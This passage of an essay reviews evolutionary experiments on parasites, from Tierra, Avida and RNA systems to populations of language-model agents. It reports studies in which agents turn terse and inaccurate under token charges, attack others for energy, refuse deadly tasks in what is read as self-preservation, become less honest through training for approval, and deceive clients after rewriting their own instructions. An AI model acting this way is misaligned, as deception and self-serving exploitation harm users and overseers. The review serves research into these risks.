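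All the programs shared a memory of 60,000 instructions and took turns on the processor. Tierra mutated them by occasionally flipping a random bit. Once programs filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, generally the oldest first, though it deleted programs that made many errors sooner.

Programs in Tierra find a routine by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern of marker instructions. In the ancestor, the pattern at the start of the copying routine is only one bit away from the pattern at the end of the whole program. A mutant with that bit flipped measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so it produces a 45-instruction daughter with no copying routine. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's memory but lets them read and run each other's code, so the daughter can use a neighbour's copying routine if there is one within search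 range, usually 200 to 400 instructions. It can reproduce almost twice as fast as its neighbour because it has only 45 instructions to copy.

Other programs then evolved to resist these parasites or exploit them:

| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine; the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out beside it |
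| Second parasite | 51 | Gets round the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own routine, and captures the processor of any parasite that uses it |
| Social type | 61 | Copies itself only when a similar program lies next to it |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor as control passes between them |

Resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested fifteen versions of the 51-instruction parasite against one resistant host, and only one version could invade. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were close relatives, and Nowak's kinship condition predicts cooperation in such a population. The social programs soon took over, but the cheats then invaded them.

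The first parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions, or about ten generations. The ancestor needs about 813 instructions to copy itself and some 375 programs fit in the memory, so a generation takes roughly 300,000 instructions. According to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the whole arms race took about a billion instructions, which is around 3,300 generations at the ancestor's pace, or 17 hours on the faster computers Ray used. Boudry expects a desire to dominate to take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. Parasitism took only about ten because it doesn't require desires. A parasite is a program that lacks a routine and runs a neighbor's unprotected copy of it.

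The parasites didn't replace their hosts. When Ray switched off mutation and ran the 45-instruction parasite with the ancestor, the two populations rose and fell in cycles. As hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper deleted these parasites, and the hosts recovered. Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started one population with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the parasite to the same starting population, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

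These parasites were also fairly harmless. They ran the host's code on their own processor time and left the host's memory alone, so they harmed hosts only by taking up space. They count as parasites rather than free-riders only because the memory was full, which is Tierra's version of the Malthusian condition.

The spread of parasites also depended on how Ray shared processor time among programs. Parasites proliferated when the rules favoured short programs, for example by giving every program an equal turn, and all of Ray's detailed ecological work used such rules. When processor time was proportional to program length, short programs lost their speed advantage, and over long runs the population jumped from programs of about 80 instructions to programs of 400 to 800. Whoever sets the rules for sharing computing time can therefore change how well parasites do without policing them individually.

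### An arms race in Avida

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues used Avida, a later system of the same kind, to study much more damaging parasites. Hosts had to perform a logic function, such as NOT or AND, to get the resources they needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect any host that performed at least one of the same functions as it did, and it then took 80% of that host's processor time.

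Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, for nearly 8,000 generations at the rate the original hosts reproduced. Parasites survived to the end in 38 of the 50 populations that had them. To escape infection, hosts had to switch to functions the parasites couldn't yet perform, which were usually harder. The hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without, although it gave hosts no extra resources.

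Most hosts performed a single function, but the average parasite could perform four or five, including ones that hosts had abandoned. Because parasites rarely lost old functions, hosts could seldom escape by returning to one. Hosts responded by evolving to switch functions more easily. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were over ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

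Zaman and colleagues then repeated the experiment, replaying the sequence of parasites from an earlier run while new hosts evolved against it. These parasites kept changing but couldn't adapt to the new hosts, which made them easier to defeat. The hosts eliminated them in 30 of 50 runs, compared with 12 when both sides could adapt.

Zaman and colleagues introduced the parasites in their Avida experiment, so it can't show whether parasites would arise on their own. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that a free-living program in Avida can't evolve into a parasite. The experiment is better evidence that hosts can live with severe parasites for thousands of generations. It's also a warning that the survivors may be more capable than anything that would have evolved without parasites.

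### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each, in a minimal programming language that lets code overwrite itself. In each round, or epoch, they joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated the two halves again, without setting any goal or rewarding any result.

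Little spread at first, but in 40% of 1,000 runs a self-copying program appeared and took over the memory within 16,000 epochs. In the run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced in detail, the first self-copying program appeared at epoch 2,355. It couldn't tolerate the zeros that built up in the memory, and a new family of self-copying programs that could tolerate them took over.

These replicators are closer to predators than parasites, since they overwrite the string they are paired with. They came to make up most of the population, but they were competing against random strings that had no defences. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one working replicator into a random memory, replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

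Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. Replicators arose about as often in runs without random mutation, and they took over within the first 128 epochs in only three runs in 1,000, which suggests that few were present at the start. Chance may still matter more than they conclude. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that the computer scientist John Koza had found self-copying programs by random search, and *BFF* (2026), a follow-up to *Computational Life*, thanks a colleague for pointing out how quickly such programs can be found at random.

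Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and even a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none by itself. Yet when they added a handwritten replicator, its copies often took over quickly. So an environment can look safe for a very long time because no replicator has arisen in it, and still be quickly taken over by one from outside.

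### Parasites in a test tube

Ray's parasite could have been an accident of how Ray wrote the ancestor, since one flipped bit was enough to produce it. Experiments with RNA provide a check, because nobody programmed its chemistry. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes a long experiment that began with one kind of RNA, which carries the code for the enzyme that copies it. This RNA diversified into several coexisting lineages of hosts and parasites, whose shares fluctuated at first. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* (Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2022) discusses a theory that such networks grow when a parasite appears, then a host that resists it, then another parasite. Ray's programs evolved in much the same order.

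Sol Spiegelman's earlier RNA experiments turned out differently. The experimenters supplied the copying enzyme, so a strand lost nothing by dropping the code for it. The strands shrank until they contained little besides the signal that the enzyme recognises. These short strands could take over completely because they didn't need a host to make the enzyme.

### Why parasites keep coming back

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that a population without parasites is bound to acquire some. Their argument has four steps:

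1. A replicator needs code for a copying machine and a signal that the machine recognises. These are usually different parts of the sequence.
2. A mutant can therefore lose some of the code for the machine and keep the signal, in which case other replicators' machines still copy it.
3. The mutant is shorter, so it copies faster than its host and spreads.
4. Hosts can keep such mutants out by checking what they copy, but the check costs something. Once the parasites have gone, hosts that skip the check do better, and the population becomes vulnerable again.

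A small model shows how good a defence has to be. Let $R$ be the number of hosts and $P$ the number of parasites, which copy $q$ times as fast. A defence of strength $d$ slows parasites by a factor of $1+d$ and hosts by a factor of $1+\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ measures how costly it is. $K$ is the number of hosts the environment has room for, and if both types die at the same rate $\delta$, then

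$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{R^2}{1+\alpha d}\left(1-\frac{R+P/q}{K}\right)-\delta R$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{q\,PR}{1+d}\left(1-\frac{R+P/q}{K}\right)-\delta P$$

The first equation contains $R^2$ because a host gets copied only when it meets another host that acts as the machine. When parasites are rare and host numbers are steady, the first equation fixes $R(1-R/K)$ at $\delta(1+\alpha d)$. Putting that into the second shows that parasites decline only if

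$$\frac{1+d}{1+\alpha d}>q$$

If parasites copy twice as fast as hosts and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the defence must be stronger than 1.25. At that strength, it cuts the parasites' copying rate by 56% and the hosts' by 11%. This seems worthwhile while parasites are present, but once they have gone, undefended hosts copy 12.5% faster than defended ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, no defence is strong enough.

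Koonin and colleagues also argue from thermodynamics that defence must use energy, because erasing information always does. The biologist Erik van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper, accepted the evolutionary argument but thought the physics irrelevant, because replicators use far more energy than the minimum that thermodynamics requires. He also suggested that perfectly defended hosts might persist alongside poorly defended ones on which the parasites live. Koonin and colleagues replied that they saw no evidence for such a system, but agreed that they hadn't proved parasites inevitable.

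The objection to the physics seems right, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the physics. Defence would still be a burden, because checking what to copy takes time and sometimes blocks something useful. Van Nimwegen's other suggestion matters more to whether parasites would dominate. Even if they always come back, they might live only on the worst-defended members of a population.

### How separation protects hosts

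In the simplest models, parasites drive both their hosts and themselves extinct. If hosts and parasites mix freely and parasites get copied twice as often, the ratio of parasites to hosts doubles every round. A population that starts with one parasite per thousand hosts has about a thousand parasites per host after twenty rounds. By then too few hosts remain to do the copying, and both types die out.

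Parasites were a serious problem for the hypercycle, a theory about the origin of life in which several kinds of molecule form a ring, each helping to copy the next. *Hypercycle* recounts John Maynard Smith's objection that selection doesn't reward a molecule for helping another kind, so a parasite that takes help and gives none should spread.

In 1991 the theoretical biologists Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg modelled the hypercycle on a surface where molecules meet only their neighbours. Their 1995 paper, *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*, describes how this changes the outcome. Each kind of molecule grows best where the kind that helps it is common, so each follows its helper across the surface in waves. With five or more kinds, the waves curl into rotating spirals. Copies made near the centre of a spiral move outwards and replace those further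 out.

*Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* explains that even a parasite that is copied faster than anything around it can be carried from the spiral's centre to its outer edge, where it decays. A parasite that starts exactly at the centre can kill the spiral, but neighbouring spirals then move into the space and usually destroy the parasite or trap it in a kind of cyst. A molecule's success therefore depends on where it is and whether its spiral survives, rather than on how fast it copies. Selection can then favour traits that put individual molecules at a disadvantage.

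Hogeweg (2025) notes in the course slides *Eco-evolutionary dynamics* that the spirals drive parasites to extinction but remain vulnerable to continual mutation. They therefore protect much better against a parasite that arrives once than against one that keeps reappearing in new forms.

Separating molecules into compartments works in a similar way. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes a model of early cells in which parasites copied 50% faster than useful genes and started as a quarter of all the molecules. They still disappeared after about 16 generations. Parasites became more common within each cell, but when cells divided, some daughters received fewer parasites by chance, and those daughters grew and divided faster.

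Hosts may also adapt by slowing down copying. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) started with a hand-designed replicator, and short parasites appeared almost immediately. The replicators also became shorter and evolved slower copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage. In the spatial model in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016), parasites became weaker when copying took longer.

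Location also helps to explain why parasites and hosts lasted together in Tierra. A parasite there could use only the copying routines near it, so it could exhaust its own neighbourhood but not the whole memory. In Avida, parasites and hosts mixed freely and still lasted together in most runs. But each Avida host copies itself, and only one parasite can infect it at a time, so there is no shared copying machinery to exhaust.

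### What carries over to AI agents

Parasites arise easily when replicators can use each other's unprotected copying machinery. Ray could have prevented the 45-instruction parasite by blocking programs from running one another's code. For AI agents, the equivalent precaution is to control who can start new agents on a shared account or write to memory that other agents load.

Parasites need their hosts, so they seldom eliminate them for good. But parasites can still dominate in the sense of being the most numerous, while hosts survive indefinitely as a minority. Koonin and colleagues note that virus particles outnumber cells by 10 to 100 to one in most environments. Sequences derived from genetic parasites also make up at least half of the DNA of vertebrates and as much as 90% in some plants.

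The limit also depends on hosts supplying something that runs out when there are fewer of them. Most AI agents don't carry their own copying machinery. People and cloud companies supply it, even to agents that contribute nothing. This makes agents more like Spiegelman's RNA, which shed everything but the signal needed for copying, than like the programs in Tierra. If an agent drove all its competitors out of business, the data centre would still be running. The agent would be limited only by what its owners or victims could pay and what they would tolerate.

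Shortness matters less for AI agents than for Ray's programs, because a long prompt takes hardly more time to copy than a short one. Agents save by costing less to run, as the terse, inaccurate agents in Pilgrim's market did. A parasitic agent would gain most by getting somebody else to pay for its computing.

Language models also remove an obstacle that Ray had to work around. Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray thought computer viruses were unlikely to evolve, and Tierra needed a specially designed language of 32 instructions. An English prompt usually still works after a few words change, so prompts can vary much more freely than the programs of 1991.

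The changes needn't be random either. Of the fifteen 51-instruction parasites that Ray tested, fourteen failed against the resistant host. An agent that could read the host's defences might write the one that succeeded on its first try. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the weakness, so intelligent variation helps both sides adapt faster and doesn't obviously favour parasites. The replayed parasites in Avida suggest that the side that adapts more slowly will lose, which is a problem for people who update their defences once a year.

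The largest difference between these experiments and a population of AI agents is that people can intervene to protect the agents, whereas no outsider protected the hosts. In Koonin's model, hosts lose their defences when parasites disappear, because the defences then burden them more than they help. People can keep paying for security in years with few attacks, which would break the cycle, although firms under competitive pressure may be tempted to save the money. People can also divide agents into separate groups, or shut everything down and restore it from backups, but a backup that includes the agents' memories may restore the parasites too.

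## Selection experiments with language-model agents

The programs in Tierra evolved through random errors in their code. The behaviour of language-model agents can change for many more reasons. A developer may train the model, a user may give it a different prompt, or the agent may think about why it lost and rewrite its own instructions. Any of these can make agents more selfish without selection. To support the evolutionary argument, an experiment needs some variants to leave more copies than others and a way to tell whether this difference caused the change in behaviour. Few experiments meet the first requirement, and even fewer meet the second.

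### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues come closest to meeting both. They ran two markets ten times each, including the one in which accuracy fell to 10%. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in every round they had to subtract one product of five-digit numbers from another. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the first market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and tokens were free. In the second, it paid one unit per token, and there were no fines.

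When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement's prompt by rewriting a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model was told only to vary the prompt, and it had the same limited information about the market's rules as the agents.

At first the two markets were about equally harsh. The agents got 37% of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens each time, so under either rule the average agent lost about 210 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. To break even, an agent had to answer at least 80% of problems correctly in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. The table shows what happened over 25 rounds, along with a third condition that had no market:

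| | Fines for errors | Charges for tokens | No market (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| New agents per run | about 19 | about 49 | 48 |
| Final agents descended from the most successful founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The market with fines reached 94% with only about nineteen new agents, fewer than the original population. Its late prompts included advice such as "Double-check your calculations". Late prompts in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

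### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell even though the market did not reward wrong answers. The market favored short answers, and language models usually calculate better when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore reduced accuracy too, much as Price's prospector collected silver while looking for gold.

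The Price equation shows how large such a side effect should be. Suppose fitness depends only on a trait $x$, such as token use, and relative fitness changes in a straight line with it:

$$\frac{f}{\bar f}=1+b\,(x-\bar x)$$

Selection then changes the average of $x$ by $b\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. It also changes the average of any other trait $y$, by $b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$. Dividing one by the other gives

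$$\frac{\Delta\bar y}{\Delta\bar x}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The strength of selection, $b$, drops out, so the change in $y$ per unit change in $x$ depends only on how the two traits vary together among the agents. A developer could therefore measure this ratio before releasing any of them. In the neutral condition, which had no selection, the correlation between accuracy and token use was already 0.78. However, the ratio holds for only one round at a time, and the relationship between the traits can change as the population does.

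Pilgrim and colleagues expect other correlations to be harder to foresee. They cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, and others in which training for human approval made models flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Experiments on power-seeking could usefully measure whether agents that earn more also ask for more permissions.

### What the neutral condition adds

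A population can also change because copies differ from their parents in a consistent direction. If the rewriting model tended to add advice about working carefully, accuracy would rise even if careful agents left no more copies than careless ones.

The neutral condition tests for this. It had no payments or fines, and in each round the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. This keeps variation and inheritance, but an agent's behavior no longer affects how many copies it leaves. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero on average, and any consistent change comes from the transmission term.

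Accuracy in the neutral populations still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.117), but the experimenters couldn't rule out a bias in the rewriting. If there was one, part of the rise to 94% in one market may have come from rewriting rather than selection, though probably less than the neutral figure suggests, because the neutral populations had more than twice as many new agents. In the market with token charges, selection would have worked against the bias, so the final accuracy of 10% should be compared with 67% rather than with the starting 37%. That makes the effect of selection about twice as large.

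Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the market with fines, which wasn't significantly larger than in the neutral condition.

### Is a silent calculator a parasite?

The terse agents live at the expense of whoever pays for their answers, but only because the market pays for wrong answers. We can't learn about power-seeking from this experiment because the agents could only give answers.

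The figures from the two markets also give a rough idea of how much checking would reverse the result. A careful agent that writes 443 tokens is right 94% of the time, while a terse one that writes 160 is right 10% of the time. If tokens cost one unit each, the careful agent pays 283 units more per answer but makes 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers, so it comes out ahead once a mistake costs more than 337 units on average. With a fine of 500 units for each mistake caught, buyers would have to check more than about two answers in three for selection to favour the careful agent. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a market that prices both traits but haven't yet run one.

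*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system that uses nearly the same bankruptcy rule to improve teams of agents. Agents gain wealth by contributing to successful work and lose it through unhelpful actions or long inactivity. The system deletes agents with negative wealth and makes mutated copies of rich ones. A silent calculator that was usually wrong should go broke in this system, so a bankruptcy rule needn't favour parasites if payments depend on useful work.

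The arithmetic experiment has other limits. It used one model and one kind of task, and the experimenters chose some of its settings after a pilot run. The agents also never interacted, so they couldn't exploit, help or punish one another.

### Selfish assistants in small and large groups

Agents do affect one another in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which simulates 512 users who imitate one another. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to be either selfish or collective. Each model wrote its strategies in advance, first in English and then as code, with 512 for each combination of model, instruction and game. This let the researchers simulate thousands of generations without calling the models again.

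The assistants play three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and everyone shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** each player again keeps or contributes a unit. Everyone receives two units if at least half contribute.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a shared stock either gently or intensively. The stock regrows, but one round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it for good.

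After four games, each user compares results with a randomly chosen user and may copy that user's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying is 50% if the two did equally well and rises to 73% at most, so selection is fairly weak. A little random mutation keeps every option available. The table shows averages over 100 runs after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

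| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because it changes how much a player loses by cooperating. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in composition. If half of all users are collective, one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and these groups do very well. A random group of 64 has practically no chance of being all collective. Selection can therefore favour collective users in small groups even though selfish ones usually beat them within a mixed group.

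The selfishness came from the researchers' prompts, and selection determined how common it became. The models' training also mattered, because the same instruction produced different behaviour in different models. When tested against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short public goods game, the strategies Gemini wrote under collective instructions cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Yet groups made up only of Gemini's selfish strategies achieved good welfare in the full-length public goods game, while groups of GPT's selfish strategies did almost as badly as possible. In groups of 64, selection nevertheless made GPT's selfish strategies the most common, with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

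The selfish assistants in the public goods game are free-riders. Those in the common pool game are closer to parasites, because intensive harvesting takes resources that the other players would have used. Tierra's parasites declined when they ran short of hosts, but depleting the stock in this game need not put the player responsible at a disadvantage, because users compare their results only with one another's and the intensive harvester still earned more than anyone else in the group. No assistant could seek power, because none could gain extra moves or keep others from playing.

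The simulation leaves out several things that might help cooperation. Assistants can't talk, build reputations or refuse to play with someone, and users care only about payoffs. Results depended on how strongly users favoured successful peers, but larger groups remained riskier at every strength of this preference the researchers tried.

### Cooperation across ten generations

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), did let agents see some of one another's past behavior. Twelve agents each started with ten units and met in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent could give any amount to the other, who received double. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to repay the gift. But donors could see what the recipient had given last time, what the recipient's partner in that encounter had given the time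 before, and so on for up to three steps.

In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the six richest agents survived after twelve rounds. Six new agents then read the survivors' advice and scores and wrote their own strategies. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that developers have since replaced.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, it fell slightly in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it was erratic, rising in several runs before collapsing. Small differences at the start may have decided Claude's results. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the three runs where cooperation rose, but only 44% and 47% in the other two. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent gave 62% at first and less to recipients who had been stingy, while a GPT-4o agent gave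 6% at first.

It isn't clear how much of this was selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors had been more generous than the agents they beat, compared with only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. This fits selection for generosity among Claude's agents and its absence among GPT-4o's. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that such a bias could explain the difference between models. They didn't include a neutral condition, which could have given newcomers the advice of six agents chosen at random.

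They also told the agents to maximise their units and explained that the best half would survive. So newcomers, unlike Pilgrim's agents, could work out what might succeed.

In another version, a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option helped the Claude populations somewhat, although they hardly used it. Gemini agents punished one another in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. A safeguard that protects cooperation among agents built on one model may therefore harm agents built on another.

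The Claude runs are evidence that competition doesn't always make agents stingier. They don't show that generous agents can withstand selfish outsiders, because Vallinder and Hughes never mixed models in one population.

### Worlds in which agents can attack

The experiments in which agents take things by force are set in simulated worlds where they need energy to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs gather food on a grid. The agents could move, collect energy, share it, use 150 units of it to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their prompt included these options and the rule that agents without energy die, but no goal.

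When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Selection had little to act on, because parents and offspring had the same model and system prompt. Some agents waited longer than others before reproducing, but the experiment didn't test whether their offspring inherited the habit.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents with 20 units of energy each next to each other in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the experimenters added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

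Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a genuine survival instinct that models absorb from human writing, and they take GPT-4o's restraint in a "game" as support. But a habit that one sentence can mostly stop seems rather shallow. Their percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one, which could be chance. Selection within the experiment can't have produced the attacks, because these trials had no generations. The attacks came from each model's training and the situation that the prompt described.

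In another test, the experimenters told agents to fetch a treasure. When the route was safe, most models always obeyed. When it crossed a deadly poison zone, four of the eight obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time. The refusals could reflect a wish to live for its own sake, but instrumental convergence could also explain them, because an agent that expects to die has reason to doubt that it will collect the treasure.

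The attackers are closer to predators than parasites because they kill the host at once and so can't keep feeding on it. Taking more energy from another agent than a task requires is also a simple form of power-seeking, but these agents had no task to judge this against.

### Does scarcity make agents more aggressive?

If Malthusian pressure favours exploitation, we might expect more attacks as survival becomes harder. Pasichnyk (2026) varied this pressure in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded and fought on a small grid, and each had to consume a fixed amount of food per turn to stay alive.

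| Food needed per turn | Successful trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure, in line with the psychological law named in the paper's title, which holds that people and animals perform best under moderate stress. But the harshest game left less time for trade because it ended after 20 turns, when nearly all the agents had died. The number of successful trades per turn still peaked under medium pressure, at 0.48, compared with about 0.2 under the mildest conditions. It then dropped to 0.28 when agents needed six units of food, but recovered to 0.40 in the harshest game.

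Attack counts have the same problem. They fell by three quarters, but the total number of actions fell too. Attacks made up roughly 12% of all actions in the mildest setting and 9% in the harshest, so hunger did not much change how aggressive these agents were. Most levels were run only once, so even the peak of 29 trades may be due to chance.

In a separate game, agents competed to reproduce. Half could propose to the other half, who decided whether to accept. No agent attacked another, which Pasichnyk attributes to the new form of competition. But this was a single run, and it also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages. The agents had three offspring in total, which inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes. They didn't inherit a way of playing, because the same language model, Claude, made every agent's decisions. The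 peaceful behaviour therefore reflects how Claude responded to the rules and can't be an evolved trait.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged agents for their thinking, as Pilgrim's second market did, but told them about the charge. Five small models answered exam questions to earn energy over 30 rounds. A model with four billion parameters lost 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and one with nine billion lost 45. Agents that ran out of energy stopped working unless another agent gave them some.

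When instructed to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active in every standard run, while the two larger ones used more energy than they gained. This happened even when each token used the same amount of energy for all model sizes, because the larger models wrote more. Hansen and colleagues didn't copy the survivors, so no selection took place. If an operator had copied them, the smaller models would presumably have spread, much as the silent calculators did.

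Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage others using few resources, but the agents rarely did so. They were more inclined to give others self-serving advice. Changing the goal in the prompt to maximising the whole group's energy, without changing the models, was enough to turn competitors into donors. Some donated so much to revive others that they themselves shut down.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to evolution because its agents reproduce, have limited lifespans and pass on personality traits with mutations. They also leave behind texts that later agents can read and change, so useful ideas can outlive the agents that had them. The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government, although some agents repeatedly took energy from others. The experiment shows that exploitation and cooperation can coexist in such a world, but not which of them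 selection favoured, because the analysis doesn't isolate which inherited traits led to more offspring.

### Training on what audiences prefer

Training can reward one behaviour over another without copying any agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. El and Zou then trained each model on the message most of them preferred and discarded the other. In the version shown below, they also trained each model to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

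This resembles selection in that messages compete and the winner shapes later messages through the model's weights. But there is no population of agents in which one kind becomes more common.

El and Zou report a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing and a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. Those are relative increases, and the underlying rates are mostly low:

| Share of messages with a problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
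|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise is for Llama's sales pitches and amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. Overall, harm increased in nine of the ten cases that El and Zou measured. The training also made messages more persuasive to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

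El and Zou compare each trained model with the same model before training. They didn't train a model on randomly chosen messages, the equivalent of Pilgrim's neutral condition, to check whether training might increase errors even when it doesn't reward them. In a simpler version of the training, for instance, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although the trained model won only 50.08% of comparisons against the original. That win rate is barely above chance, so greater success can hardly explain the rise in misrepresentation.

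The results are good evidence that training for approval can make a model somewhat less honest. They would support the evolutionary argument more directly if customers then chose the less honest model and companies ran more copies of it.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt by itself. In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-evolving if its changes aim at some measure of success, last beyond the current session, and don't need a person's approval each time. They treat the evolution of whole populations as a separate category. When a single agent improves its prompt, selection among agents begins only if that prompt gets copied more than others.

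Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested agents of this kind in simulated bids for contracts. Two agents told a client why it should hire them, and each had a private profile that listed its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played the client, who couldn't see the profiles. It also served as an auditor who could. After one session, the agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. Ying and colleagues did this with six models in 50 scenarios. When nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive, the results ranged as follows:

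| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contained deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents were deceptive from the start, so most of their deception came from the models and the situation. Rewriting made deception more frequent and may have taught the agents to deceive more skilfully, but they may also have learned to present bids better in general. When the instructions for reflection asked for honesty, Gemini deceived less often, in about 40% of turns, and won every contract.

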